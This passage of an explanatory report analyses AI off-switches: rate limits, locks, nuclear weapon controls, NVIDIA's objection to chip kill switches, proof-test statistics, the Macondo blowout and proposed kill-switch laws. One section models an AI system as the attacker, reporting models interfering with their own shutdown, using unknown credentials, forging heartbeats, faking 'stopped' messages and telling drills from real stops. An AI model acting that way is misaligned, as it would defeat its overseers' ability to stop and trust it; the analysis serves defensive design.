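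| Shared control | Two companies, or a company and the regulator, must agree to take over a meter | One of them may be unreachable |
| Backup key | A key kept offline in a vault overrides a stolen one | Somebody has to fetch it |
| Local override | A customer whose credit has run out can press a button for a small reserve | Somebody could use it to undo a real stop |

A rate limit of five halls an hour would give staff time to notice a forged command before it did much damage, but a real shutdown of all 100 of the company's halls would take 20 hours. A rate limit can also slow recovery from an attack. Anderson and Fuloria wanted other companies to be able to rescue the customers of one that had lost its key. With a limit of 5,000 meters a day, rescuing four million customers would take more than two years unless the regulator lifted the limit.

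An emergency "on" switch in every home would help against a blackout, but Anderson and Fuloria point out that criminals could use it to get electricity without paying. They also suggest using the off switch less, so that an attacker has fewer switch-off commands to abuse. When electricity is scarce, a company could raise the price for customers who have agreed to reduce their use, instead of disconnecting them.

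A smaller attack of this kind happened in Austin, Texas, earlier in 2010, when more than 100 drivers found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop. The dealership that sold the cars had fitted them with devices for disabling them remotely if the buyer fell behind on payments. Police arrested a man whom the dealership had recently laid off, and said he had sent the commands over the internet using another employee's login. The dealership had closed his own account, but the system could not detect that someone else was using a valid password. The trouble ended when the dealership reset its employees' passwords.

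### What a stronger lock costs

The dealership could have required more than a password, but each login, key or second approver that keeps out an attacker can also keep out an operator who needs to stop the system. Security therefore conflicts with availability, the ability to use the shutdown mechanism when needed.

Suppose attackers forge a stop at the imaginary hall once in 20 years if its operator needs only a password. The company could also require a hardware key, a small device that the operator plugs into the console. This prevents nine out of ten forged stops, but in 1 per cent of emergencies the operator can't find the key or it doesn't work. Requiring a second person's approval as well prevents nine out of ten of the remaining forged stops, but in 5 per cent of emergencies no suitable person answers the phone.

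| Checks on a remote stop | Forged stops a year | Remote path fails | Hall fails to stop | Hall without a handle fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 0.05 | 2% | 0.20% | 2.1% |
| Password and hardware key | 0.005 | 3% | 0.25% | 3.1% |
| Password, hardware key and second approver | 0.0005 | 8% | 0.50% | 8.1% |

The hardware key prevents 0.045 forged stops a year. If an emergency occurs every ten years, the key also adds 0.00005 missed stops a year. It is therefore worth having unless a missed stop does more than 900 times the harm of a forged one. For the second approver, this break-even ratio is only 18, because few forged stops are left to prevent and people are harder to reach than a key. Without the handle, the ratios fall to 45 for the key and 0.9 for the approver, so a second approver is worth having only if a forged stop does more harm than a missed one.

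Checks also take time. If finding a second approver takes five minutes, the remote trigger loses half its advantage over the guard's ten-minute walk to the breaker.

A company can avoid part of this conflict by making a stop easier than a restart. One person could stop the hall, but two would have to agree that the stop was false before restarting it. If they can do that within minutes, a forged stop does less harm, and the company can use weaker protection for the stop command. This arrangement would suit a training run better than a hospital's AI system, where even a few minutes of downtime might do harm.

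### Always and never

Nuclear weapons designers call this conflict the always/never problem. A weapon must always work when someone with authority orders its use, and it must never work otherwise.

In the early years of the Cold War, little prevented the unauthorized use of American nuclear weapons in Europe. At an airfield in Germany, inspectors found an aircraft on alert, armed with working American nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked how he would stop the pilot from taking off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead.

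President Kennedy halted the spread of nuclear weapons among the NATO allies, and government laboratories began an urgent programme that produced a lock called the permissive action link. War on the Rocks describes it as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. Military leaders resisted because a lock that prevents unauthorised use can also prevent authorised use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness".

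The earliest locks had three-digit combinations. Some later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the code. Newer versions take six or twelve digits, and a weapon disables itself if someone enters too many wrong codes or tries to bypass the lock. It then has to go back to the factory. This is useful if a thief has the weapon, but it also lets someone who doesn't know the code put the weapon out of use.

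Many computer logins lock an account after several wrong passwords, which lets an attacker lock out the real user. If the console used to shut down an AI system locks after five wrong passwords, an attacker can block a real shutdown by entering that many into the operator's account. It would be safer for the console to slow down repeated attempts and alert staff than to lock the account.

For many years the navy did not use permissive action links on its submarines, because thieves were unlikely to get hold of a weapon at sea and a submarine might not be able to receive a code. A launch instead required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. This guarded against unauthorized launches without depending on a radio link, although the navy later added a coded control.

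People may also defeat a lock because they fear it will get in their way. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, claimed that the unlock code in America's Minuteman missile silos was eight zeros, and that launch checklists required crews to confirm this setting until 1977. The US Air Force later told a congressional committee that nobody had used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, but the code could have been set to zeros without anyone using it. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused permissive action links with use control systems, which are separate devices. If Blair was right about the zeros, the lock was useless whichever type it was, like an emergency button that staff have left in bypass.

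The military eventually accepted the locks partly because they let commanders spread weapons over more sites, where an enemy would find it harder to destroy them all, without losing control of them. Similarly, if an AI company authenticates stop commands by checking who sent them, it could safely give more people in more places the power to send them.

Anderson and Fuloria draw another lesson from nuclear command. If the president alone could release the weapons, an enemy could make the whole arsenal useless by killing one person. Planners therefore arranged for command to pass quickly to successors, and in wartime certain combinations of more junior officers could also authorise some weapons. An AI company has the same problem if only its chief executive can order a stop, because no one can give the order while the chief executive is unreachable, for example on a plane.

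An operator who worries more about missed stops than false ones should accept a weaker lock on the off-switch than a bomb designer would accept on a nuclear weapon. If the off-switch's lock jams, the AI system keeps running, whereas a jammed lock on a bomb leaves it inert, which hurts nobody in peacetime.

### NVIDIA's objection to a switch in the chip

The most public argument about these risks is over off-switches in AI chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that NVIDIA opposed them in an August 2025 blog post, after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks.

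NVIDIA argues in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch wired into a chip would be a permanent flaw and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its chips are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems, so an attacker who took over the switch could do harm far beyond AI. NVIDIA believes security comes from layers of safeguards that no single flaw can defeat, whereas a kill switch is a single control that can override every layer.

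NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that let the US government read people's messages using keys held in reserve. Researchers found flaws in the design, and users distrusted it. NVIDIA also objects to taking control away from a chip's owner. It accepts features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the user chooses them. But it compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, which is similar to what the drivers in Austin had.

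Petrie published his design for embedded off-switches a month later. It answers part of NVIDIA's objection, though it wasn't written as a reply. One of its stated goals is to stop anyone from using the mechanism to block legitimate use. The main design keeps no secrets on the chip, so a thief who takes one apart learns nothing that would unlock or disable another. Several independent parties would have to cooperate to sign a licence, and separate batches of chips could have separate keys, so that one stolen key would affect only one batch. A thief could use that key only to keep chips running, not to stop anyone else's.

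*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that if chips varied in design, an attacker who defeated one design could reach only a fraction of the chips.

These measures don't fully answer NVIDIA's objection. Petrie's thousands of circuits make it hard to run a chip without permission, but they all need licences from the same authority, which remains a single point of failure. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) identifies another in a rival design, which puts all the checks in one processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread across a chip, but an attacker has to defeat only that enclosure.

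Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections do, rather than make it impossible. That could be enough to enforce a treaty, but it would help less with an emergency stop, because an inspector might not find the broken seal until a month after the stop was needed.

NVIDIA's argument is strongest against a secret switch that can be triggered over a network, and weaker against a public licensing scheme, where an attacker can't shut anyone down with a stolen key. The comparison to the Clipper chip is also loose, because that chip gave the government access to private messages, and an off-switch doesn't need that access.

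Some supporters of hardware controls agree with NVIDIA about kill switches. CAIS Action Fund defends only location checks, which use software that times a signal to locate a chip to within about 50 miles. The software can't turn the chip off. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, was close to passing in December 2026 as part of a defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

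NVIDIA doesn't oppose every way of stopping AI systems. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* lists NVIDIA's Sentry, launched in September 2026, among the products that monitor AI agents and quarantine those that exceed their limits. Selling Sentry is consistent with the blog post if customers control it themselves.

Locks and signatures also can't prevent misuse by people who are authorized to hold the keys. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, calls a government kill switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Reason also describes a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its supporters abandoned partly because it would have created a single point of failure and threatened free speech. Requiring several independent authorities to agree would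 make abuse harder, but it would also cause more necessary shutdowns to be missed.

Attackers could also forge a government order to shut down a system. Under the House bill, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, so one that receives a convincing fake might well obey it before checking whether it is real.

### When the AI system is the attacker

The hall's fault tree multiplies H by R on the assumption that the remote path is no more likely to be broken during an emergency than at any other time. That is reasonable for a fire in another part of the building, but wrong for an AI system breaking into computers, because the remote path consists largely of computers: a console, a login server and a network. The AI system could then cause both the emergency and the failure of the remote trigger.

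Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. Colgan and colleagues also report that agents have acquired and used passwords and accounts that their operators didn't know about. An attack on a remote trigger would require this kind of access.

If the AI system can always block the remote path, R becomes 1 and the hall's failure on demand returns to 5.1 per cent, the same as with only the handle. If the owners have replaced the handle with a button that shares a controller with the remote trigger, the AI system can disable both by attacking the controller, and the stop is then certain to fail. The table shows what happens if the attack works only some of the time.

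| Emergencies in which the AI system blocks the remote path or controller | Separate handle | Button on the shared controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.25% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 11% |
| All | 5.1% | 100% |

The shared controller was clearly better than the handle alone against accidents, but it loses that advantage if the AI system can disable it in more than about 4 per cent of emergencies. A separate remote trigger avoids this risk because the handle still works even if the remote path fails completely.

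The escalating responses to a national emergency have the same weakness, because an AI system could disable several of them at once. It could also persuade the developer not to act, or keep people from agreeing in time that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues describe a combination of such failures as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

Extra remote triggers help less against such a system than the earlier calculations suggest. A second remote path through another network protects well against a broken cable, but an AI system that has taken over the operator's account can block both paths. A default to stop becomes more valuable. When accidents were the only threat, stopping the hall whenever the heartbeat ceased was worthwhile only if a missed stop did about 73,000 times as much harm as a false shutdown. If the AI system cuts the link in every emergency,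 that ratio falls to about 1,200, because cutting the link now stops the hall. The benefit disappears if the AI system can send the heartbeat itself, so the key that signs the heartbeat has to be on equipment that the AI system can't reach.

The AI system cannot reach the handle, but it may be able to influence the people who would pull it. If it feeds them false readings and they miss half of all emergencies as a result, H rises from 0.05 to 0.5. If the remote path is also blocked, the hall fails to stop half the time. A power meter with its own wiring and a wall dial would help in some of these cases, because staff could see that the racks were drawing far more electricity than the screens showed.

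## Testing a shutdown mechanism and proving that it works

A power meter can show whether a shutdown worked, but only after someone has attempted one. The shutdown mechanism is otherwise idle, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for years. For example, if the shunt-trip coil burns out in March and an emergency occurs in November, the data hall will have had no remote trigger for eight months. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, which are periodic trials of the mechanism when there is no emergency.

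### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose hidden faults arise at a rate of λ a year, and staff test the mechanism every T years and immediately repair whatever they find. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval, T/2. The mechanism is therefore broken for a fraction λ × T/2 of the time, and an emergency at a random moment meets a broken mechanism with the same probability:

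average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

At 0.02 faults a year, or one every 50 years, yearly tests give a risk of 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1 per cent. Monthly tests give about 0.08 per cent. The formula slightly overstates the risk because a mechanism that is already broken can't break again. The error is small unless the interval between tests is very long. With a test every ten years, the formula gives 10 per cent and the exact answer is 9.4 per cent.

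The hall's fault tree gave the coil and its power supply a combined failure probability of 0.005. If the two together develop 0.02 hidden faults a year, that figure is right only if staff test them every six months. Testing them only every ten years would raise the hall's average probability of failure on demand from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. The breaker's failure probability of 0.001 corresponds to 0.002 hidden faults a year and a yearly test. Testing the breaker only every ten years would be worse, because it would then fail on 1 per cent of demands and the hall on 1.1 per cent.

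Testing matters even more for parts that back each other up. If two coils each fail 1 per cent of the time on average, and staff test both on the same day each year, both will fail together in about 1.3 of every 10,000 demands (λ²T²/3, where λ is the failure rate of each coil and T is the time between tests). This is higher than the 1 in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the two averages, because both coils are most likely to be broken just before the test. Testing them six months apart lowers the figure to about 0.8. It also shortens the average time staff take to discover a cause that has disabled both coils from six months to three.

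Tests have costs too. The next table assumes that the remote path is out of action for an hour during each test.

| Test interval | Broken by a hidden fault | Out of action for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Monthly | 0.08% | 0.14% | 0.22% |
| Weekly | 0.02% | 0.59% | 0.61% |

Weekly tests are worse than monthly ones here, unless staff can end a test at once when a real emergency begins. Frequent testing can also wear out the equipment, as heavy use may have done at Salem.

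A full test of the hall's breaker has a more obvious cost, because it turns off the hall. If each test costs c, emergencies occur D times a year and a missed stop costs M, the yearly cost of testing and of hidden faults is c/T + D × M × λT/2. It is lowest when:

T = √(2c / (D × M × λ))

Suppose a planned shutdown costs $10,000 and the hall faces an emergency every ten years. The owners should test the breaker about every three years if a failed emergency shutdown would cost $10 million, and about every four months if it would cost $1 billion.

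### Testing part of the mechanism

Engineers can often test most of a mechanism without setting it off. In chemical plants, they move an emergency valve a small part of the way and back while the plant keeps running, which shows that the valve hasn't seized. An electrician could similarly test the shunt-trip coil with a current too weak to release the breaker. This would reveal a burnt-out winding or a cut wire, but not a jammed latch.

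If a partial test reveals a fraction θ of the faults, and staff carry it out every T₁ years with a full test every T₂ years, failure on demand averages:

θλT₁/2 + (1 − θ)λT₂/2

Suppose a shutdown mechanism develops 0.02 faults a year and staff carry out a full test every year. The probability that it fails on demand is about 1 per cent. Adding a monthly partial test that reveals 70 per cent of the faults lowers this to about 0.36 per cent. But if the company uses the partial tests to justify a full test only every ten years, the probability rises to about 3 per cent, nearly all of it from faults that the partial test can't reveal.

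### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function needed no more than once a year, the level depends on the average probability of failure on demand. The last column assigns some of the hall's arrangements to levels based only on this probability.

| Level | Average failure on demand | Arrangement of the hall in this range |
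|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | Handle only (5.1%) |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | Handle and remote trigger (0.2%) |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | Three triggers and two breakers with Salem's degree of dependence (0.02%) |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | Three triggers and two independent breakers (0.002%) |

A function needs more than a low enough failure rate to qualify for a level. The standard also limits how far the function may depend on a single part, and it prescribes methods for designing, checking and changing the software. These requirements cover mistakes that have no meaningful failure rate. Each level is ten times as demanding as the one below it, so an assumption about shared causes of failure can change a function's level by one, as the two breakers in the table show.

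### The blowout preventer at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and an explosion and fire on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a 400-ton stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well. Its last resort was the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drillpipe and close off the well.

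The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) describes several ways to close the blades in an emergency. The crew could press a button on the rig, or an underwater robot could operate the preventer directly. The blades would also close automatically if the upper part of the preventer broke away, or if the preventer lost both its hydraulic supply and its signals from the rig. This last function, called the deadman, stopped the well by default, like the hall's heartbeat. All these methods depended on the same blades, much as the hall's triggers depend on one breaker.

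Two control pods, one blue and one yellow, could each carry out the deadman's command, and both had hidden faults. A wiring mistake in the blue pod had drained its 27-volt battery and left the pod dead. In the yellow pod, two coils were supposed to work together to open a hydraulic valve, but another wiring mistake made them work against each other. If both had received power, the valve would have stayed shut. But a second battery had also run down, probably disabling one of the coils, so the other opened the valve alone.

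The deadman therefore appears to have worked because one fault cancelled another. It still didn't seal the well. The pressure difference between the inside and outside of the drillpipe had probably buckled the pipe and left it off-centre, and the blades closed only part of the way.

Transocean, which owned the rig, and BP, which owned the well, carried out routine inspections and tested the preventer every week. The weekly tests covered the parts the crew needed for daily drilling. In normal operation the rig supplied the pods with power, so an ordinary test would not have shown that a backup battery was flat. Neither American regulations nor the industry's recommended practices required anyone to test the deadman. The board found that the two wiring mistakes could not have passed the manufacturer's factory test, which suggests that they arose later or that nobody ran the full test.

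Testing the preventer as a whole also hid faults in its parts. In Control Global's *Massive Oil Spills*, an investigator from the board explains that the companies tested the whole device instead of its separate safety systems, and that separate tests would probably have revealed the wiring faults and the dead battery. A device with two pods passes a whole-device test as long as either pod works. If each pod develops 0.02 hidden faults a year on average, then after ten years of passing such tests there is about a 30 per cent chance that one pod is dead. With separate yearly tests, the chance at any time is about 2 per cent.

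American rules now call for tests of the deadman, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned in 2014 that the same faults could still go undetected. It also found that the blades did not meet the manufacturer's published limits for the drillpipe the rig had used for all drilling before the day of the accident. A test that closes the blades with no pipe between them can't show that they are too weak to cut it.

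Staff at the hall should test the handle and the remote trigger separately, and try the trigger once with the shunt-trip running on its backup supply. They should also run some tests while the AI system is busy, because a software stop that works on an idle system may be much slower on one that is running thousands of tasks.

### How many trials are enough

Proof tests also provide evidence of how reliable the mechanism is, though less than people might expect. Suppose a company wants to show that its mechanism works at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If the true rate were exactly 99.9 per cent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent after 2,995 trials. A company that has seen no failures by then can claim at least 99.9 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence. In general, ruling out a failure probability of p at that confidence level takes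 about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Reliability to show with 95% confidence | Trials, with no failures | Time needed at one trial a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2.4 years |
| 99% | 299 | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 250 years |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | 2,500 years |

If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed to demonstrate 99.9 per cent reliability rises to about 4,700. The mechanism also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that is exactly 99.9 per cent reliable would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only 5 per cent of the time, while one that fails a tenth as often would do so 74 per cent of the time.

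A company with 100 identical halls could complete 2,995 trials in two and a half years by testing each hall once a month. The result would be an average across the halls, so one badly wired hall could go unnoticed among 99 good ones. Even large industries struggle to collect enough evidence for stronger claims. Westinghouse reactors had 5,107 shutdowns and tests without a complete failure, which rules out only a failure probability above about 0.06 per cent at the same confidence.

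American launch rules set the same figure, 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, for the systems that destroy stray rockets. The Federal Aviation Administration treats it as a design reliability, which engineers support with analysis and tests rather than by destroying 3,000 rockets. They duplicate critical parts so that no single fault disables the system, expose sample parts to more heat and vibration than they expect in flight, test each unit before launch, and calculate the whole system's reliability from data on its parts.

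This is reasonable, but the calculation then depends on the same assumptions as any fault tree, including that failures are independent. It may also cover only whether the mechanism activates, and not whether it is strong enough to work. On the Starship flight, for example, the charges fired but were too weak.

### Why software needs different tests

Testers can estimate a coil's reliability from repeated trials because each trial is another chance for it to fail. Software given the same input in the same conditions usually does the same thing, so 3,000 identical trials may provide no more evidence than one.

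Suppose a stop program requests a list of running agents but stops only the first 1,000, because the programmer forgot to request the rest of the list. It will pass every drill with fewer than 1,000 agents. With 1,200 agents, about as many as communicated before the attack on Hugging Face, it will leave 200 running every time. Whether the program fails depends entirely on the number of agents, so repeating the smaller drills will never reveal the fault.

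Trials can still measure how reliable software is if they fairly sample the conditions in which people will need it. Emergencies are hard to sample because they are rare and often unlike earlier ones. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, pointed out in 1993 that a good record proves little even under fair conditions. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a year without failing should give it only about an even chance of doing so for another year.

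If an AI system could tell drills from real shutdowns, the drills would be an even less representative sample, because the system might behave differently in an emergency.

Varied tests reveal more than repeated ones. Staff can try the stop with an expired password, with the network half broken, during a software update, or while the supervisor program is replacing crashed copies. They can draw more cases from the unsafe commands listed in an STPA hazard analysis, and independent programmers can read the code to look for any the list missed. Engineers can also keep the last step of the shutdown simple enough to check completely. For example, a relay that opens a breaker has far fewer possible states than a program that finds and stops 1,200 agents.

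### Confirming that the system has stopped

In a drill or an emergency, somebody has to confirm that the AI system has stopped running. A status message on the operator's screen may not prove this, because such messages often show only that a command was sent. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light in the control room went out when a relief valve received the signal to close. But the valve had stuck open, and for more than two hours the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water through it.

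A message from the AI system that it has stopped is even weaker evidence, because whatever sent it must still have been running. A system working against its operators may also send whatever message will make them stop looking. Hearing nothing from the system doesn't prove that it has stopped either, since a broken network link has the same effect.

The value of a confirmation depends mainly on how often it wrongly reports success after a failed stop. The hall fails to stop in 0.2 per cent of emergencies. Suppose the screen shows "stopped" after almost every successful stop, but also after half of the failed ones. Seeing the message then lowers the chance that the hall is still running only from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. If the operator relied instead on a separate power meter that wrongly showed the racks as off once in 1,000 failed stops, a reading of "off" would lower the chance to about 2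 in a million. The meter has to measure power at the racks, because the hall can run without the grid.

After a software stop, staff can look for network traffic at equipment that the AI system doesn't control, test from outside whether its old credentials still work, and ask the cloud provider which machines are still incurring charges. They should repeat these checks later in case a supervisor program has started new copies. A single check may be too early or too narrow, as OpenAI's was after the Hugging Face attack.

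A good drill tests all five stages of the shutdown path. It begins with a simulated sign of danger, not with an operator already at the console, and ends when someone has independently confirmed the stop. Staff can then compare the total time with the time budget and see whether the people on duty knew they were allowed to act.

### What lawmakers would require

Lawmakers have focused more on whether companies have an off-switch than on whether it works. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) argues that no rule currently requires developers of powerful models to maintain a working way to intervene. The bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earned their company at least $500 million in the previous year.

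The July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives would require these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop the model from processing requests, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Each of these functions could have its own hidden faults. The text sets no reliability target, no maximum time for a stop and no schedule of tests or drills. After an order, a company would have to carry out the required steps "as soon as practicable". Homeland security officials would publish shutdown standards within 180 days, but companies could choose whether to follow them.

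The bill has stronger rules for confirming that a shutdown order was carried out. After a company reports that it has complied, officials must check through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. An inspection protects best against a false report, because telemetry, the data that a system sends about its own operation, may have the same weakness as a status message. But this check comes after a real emergency order, which is too late to discover that the switch stopped working long before.

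Under the bill, a company that corrects a technical defect within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the law. This removes a reason to avoid looking for faults, but it doesn't give companies a reason to look, because a company that never tests its switch may never discover a defect. The bill also excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from the incidents that companies must report, so a company probably wouldn't have to report an AI system that sabotaged its own shutdown during a drill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach at Hugging Face began in a test with a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

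Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul's objection blocked that request, but the Senate can still consider the bill through its regular process. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

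The EU's AI Act covers different systems, those it classes as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or running critical infrastructure. Once the rules for these systems take effect, Article 14 will require them to be designed so that people can oversee them. As appropriate to the system, the people in charge must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". This condition matters because a vehicle that loses its AI driver on a motorway is hardly safe, even though the AI has stopped. The Kill Switch Act does not mention a safe state, though officials would have to consider moving dependent services to a backup.

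Article 14 has no reliability figure either. Article 9 of the same law requires developers to test high-risk systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A developer could set such a threshold for the stop button, but the law doesn't specify what it should be or how often to test the button afterwards.

California has come closest to proposing regular proof tests. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* recalls. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend, with outside experts, whether the law should require a kill switch, with an independent organisation verifying on an ongoing basis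 that it works. The order itself doesn't require a kill switch, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

The experts first had to settle what they were verifying. Newsom said that an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*. The organisations that might do the checking don't have their rules yet. SB 813, the law that creates these organisations, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to the California State Senate, sets up a voluntary scheme. The state has until May to publish the criteria for joining.

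If California requires ongoing verification, it will also have to decide how much is enough. A verifier who watched one successful stop a month for a year could claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the switch works at least 78 per cent of the time. Checking the wiring, the code and the maintenance records would probably strengthen that claim more than another year of successful stops.

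## Choosing between a manual control and a remote system

Tests can show how well an installed shutdown mechanism works, but an owner who is still choosing one has to decide whether a manual control is enough on its own. Engineers usually favor redundancy, but the sociologist Charles Perrow and the political scientist Scott Sagan, both critics of safety devices, have argued that it can make a system less safe.

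### Can a safety device do harm?

Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the accident at Three Mile Island. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains the two properties it rests on. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects many others. Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have an unforeseeable accident, and that extra safety devices add to the complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted.

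After the attacks of September 2001, American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons that Norman (2004) illustrates in *With safety and security, more can be less*. First, one cause can disable all the duplicate safeguards. Second, people check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it. Third, people who feel safer take more risks, as drivers with seat belts do. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket.

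The argument against adding a second trigger to an off-switch has three premises: the trigger adds parts that can interact in unforeseen ways; people who know about it become less watchful or run the AI system closer to its limits; and the harm from these effects outweighs the trigger's benefit.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes an imaginary aircraft that satisfies an equivalent of the last premise. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.99², or 2.0 per cent, and the chance that both fail without exploding is 0.09², or 0.8 per cent, for a total of 2.8 per cent. With four engines, a complete loss of power is very unlikely, but the chance of an explosion rises to 3.9 per cent. Boeing made the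 same argument, with very different probabilities, for giving its 777 two engines.

A remote trigger usually fails by either doing nothing or shutting the hall down by mistake, and the handle still works in both cases. It rarely fails like an exploding engine, which can damage the systems around it. To cause the kind of harm Downer describes, the trigger would have to disable the handle too, as the shared controller did.

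### How large would the effect have to be?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown only that more guards might reduce security. In Sagan's example, a single guard has a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming each succeeds or fails independently.

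| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A sixth guard either ruins the defence or makes almost no difference, depending on the assumption. Bunn thought theory alone couldn't settle which assumption was right, and recommended collecting data from mock attacks. Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a growing guard force in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation built on those hypotheses can't show how strong the effects are at a real site.

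For the imaginary hall, we can at least calculate how much staff would have to neglect the handle to cancel the benefit of adding a remote trigger. In the thinly staffed hall, even if staff never touched the handle again, shutdown would fail in only 2.1 per cent of emergencies, compared with 5.1 per cent with the handle alone. In the fully staffed hall, where the handle alone fails in 0.6 per cent of emergencies, the benefit would disappear only if staff went from missing 1 emergency in 200 to missing 1 in 4. If the remote operator also relied on the staff to act, much less neglect would cancel the benefit, because it would be gone once staff and operator each failed to act in about 7 per cent of emergencies.

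Riskier operation would cause more emergencies. In the thinly staffed hall, the remote trigger makes a missed stop about 25 times less likely, so emergencies would have to become about 25 times as frequent to cancel the improvement. In the fully staffed hall, they would only have to become five or six times as frequent. Sagan's warning therefore matters most where the existing control is already reliable.

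The record of reactor shutdown systems gives some support to redundancy. Drawing on operating experience, Idaho National Laboratory estimated about 6 failures per million demands for the automatic system in General Electric's reactors, while past estimates had typically ranged from 10 to 30. Its estimates for Babcock & Wilcox's reactors were comparable to earlier ones. If hidden interactions made these systems much less reliable than engineers believed, the new estimates should have been worse than the older ones.

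In most designs, the same studies credited a manual switch with preventing about half or more of the automatic system's failures. This is weaker evidence against Sagan, because a fault tree in which the operator can only help cannot show the operator doing harm. The changes to the trip breakers after Salem are a better test because they altered real equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* attributes the breakers' improvement to these changes and better maintenance.

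Dulac and colleagues accept that redundancy adds complexity, but think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered no other way to make a system safer. They would rather remove a hazard, simplify the design or loosen the links between its parts, and rank protection systems among the least effective and most costly measures. A laboratory that keeps its test agents off the internet should need its off-switch less often. It would still want one for failures it hadn't foreseen, just as, in Dulac and colleagues' example, a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

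### Four designs

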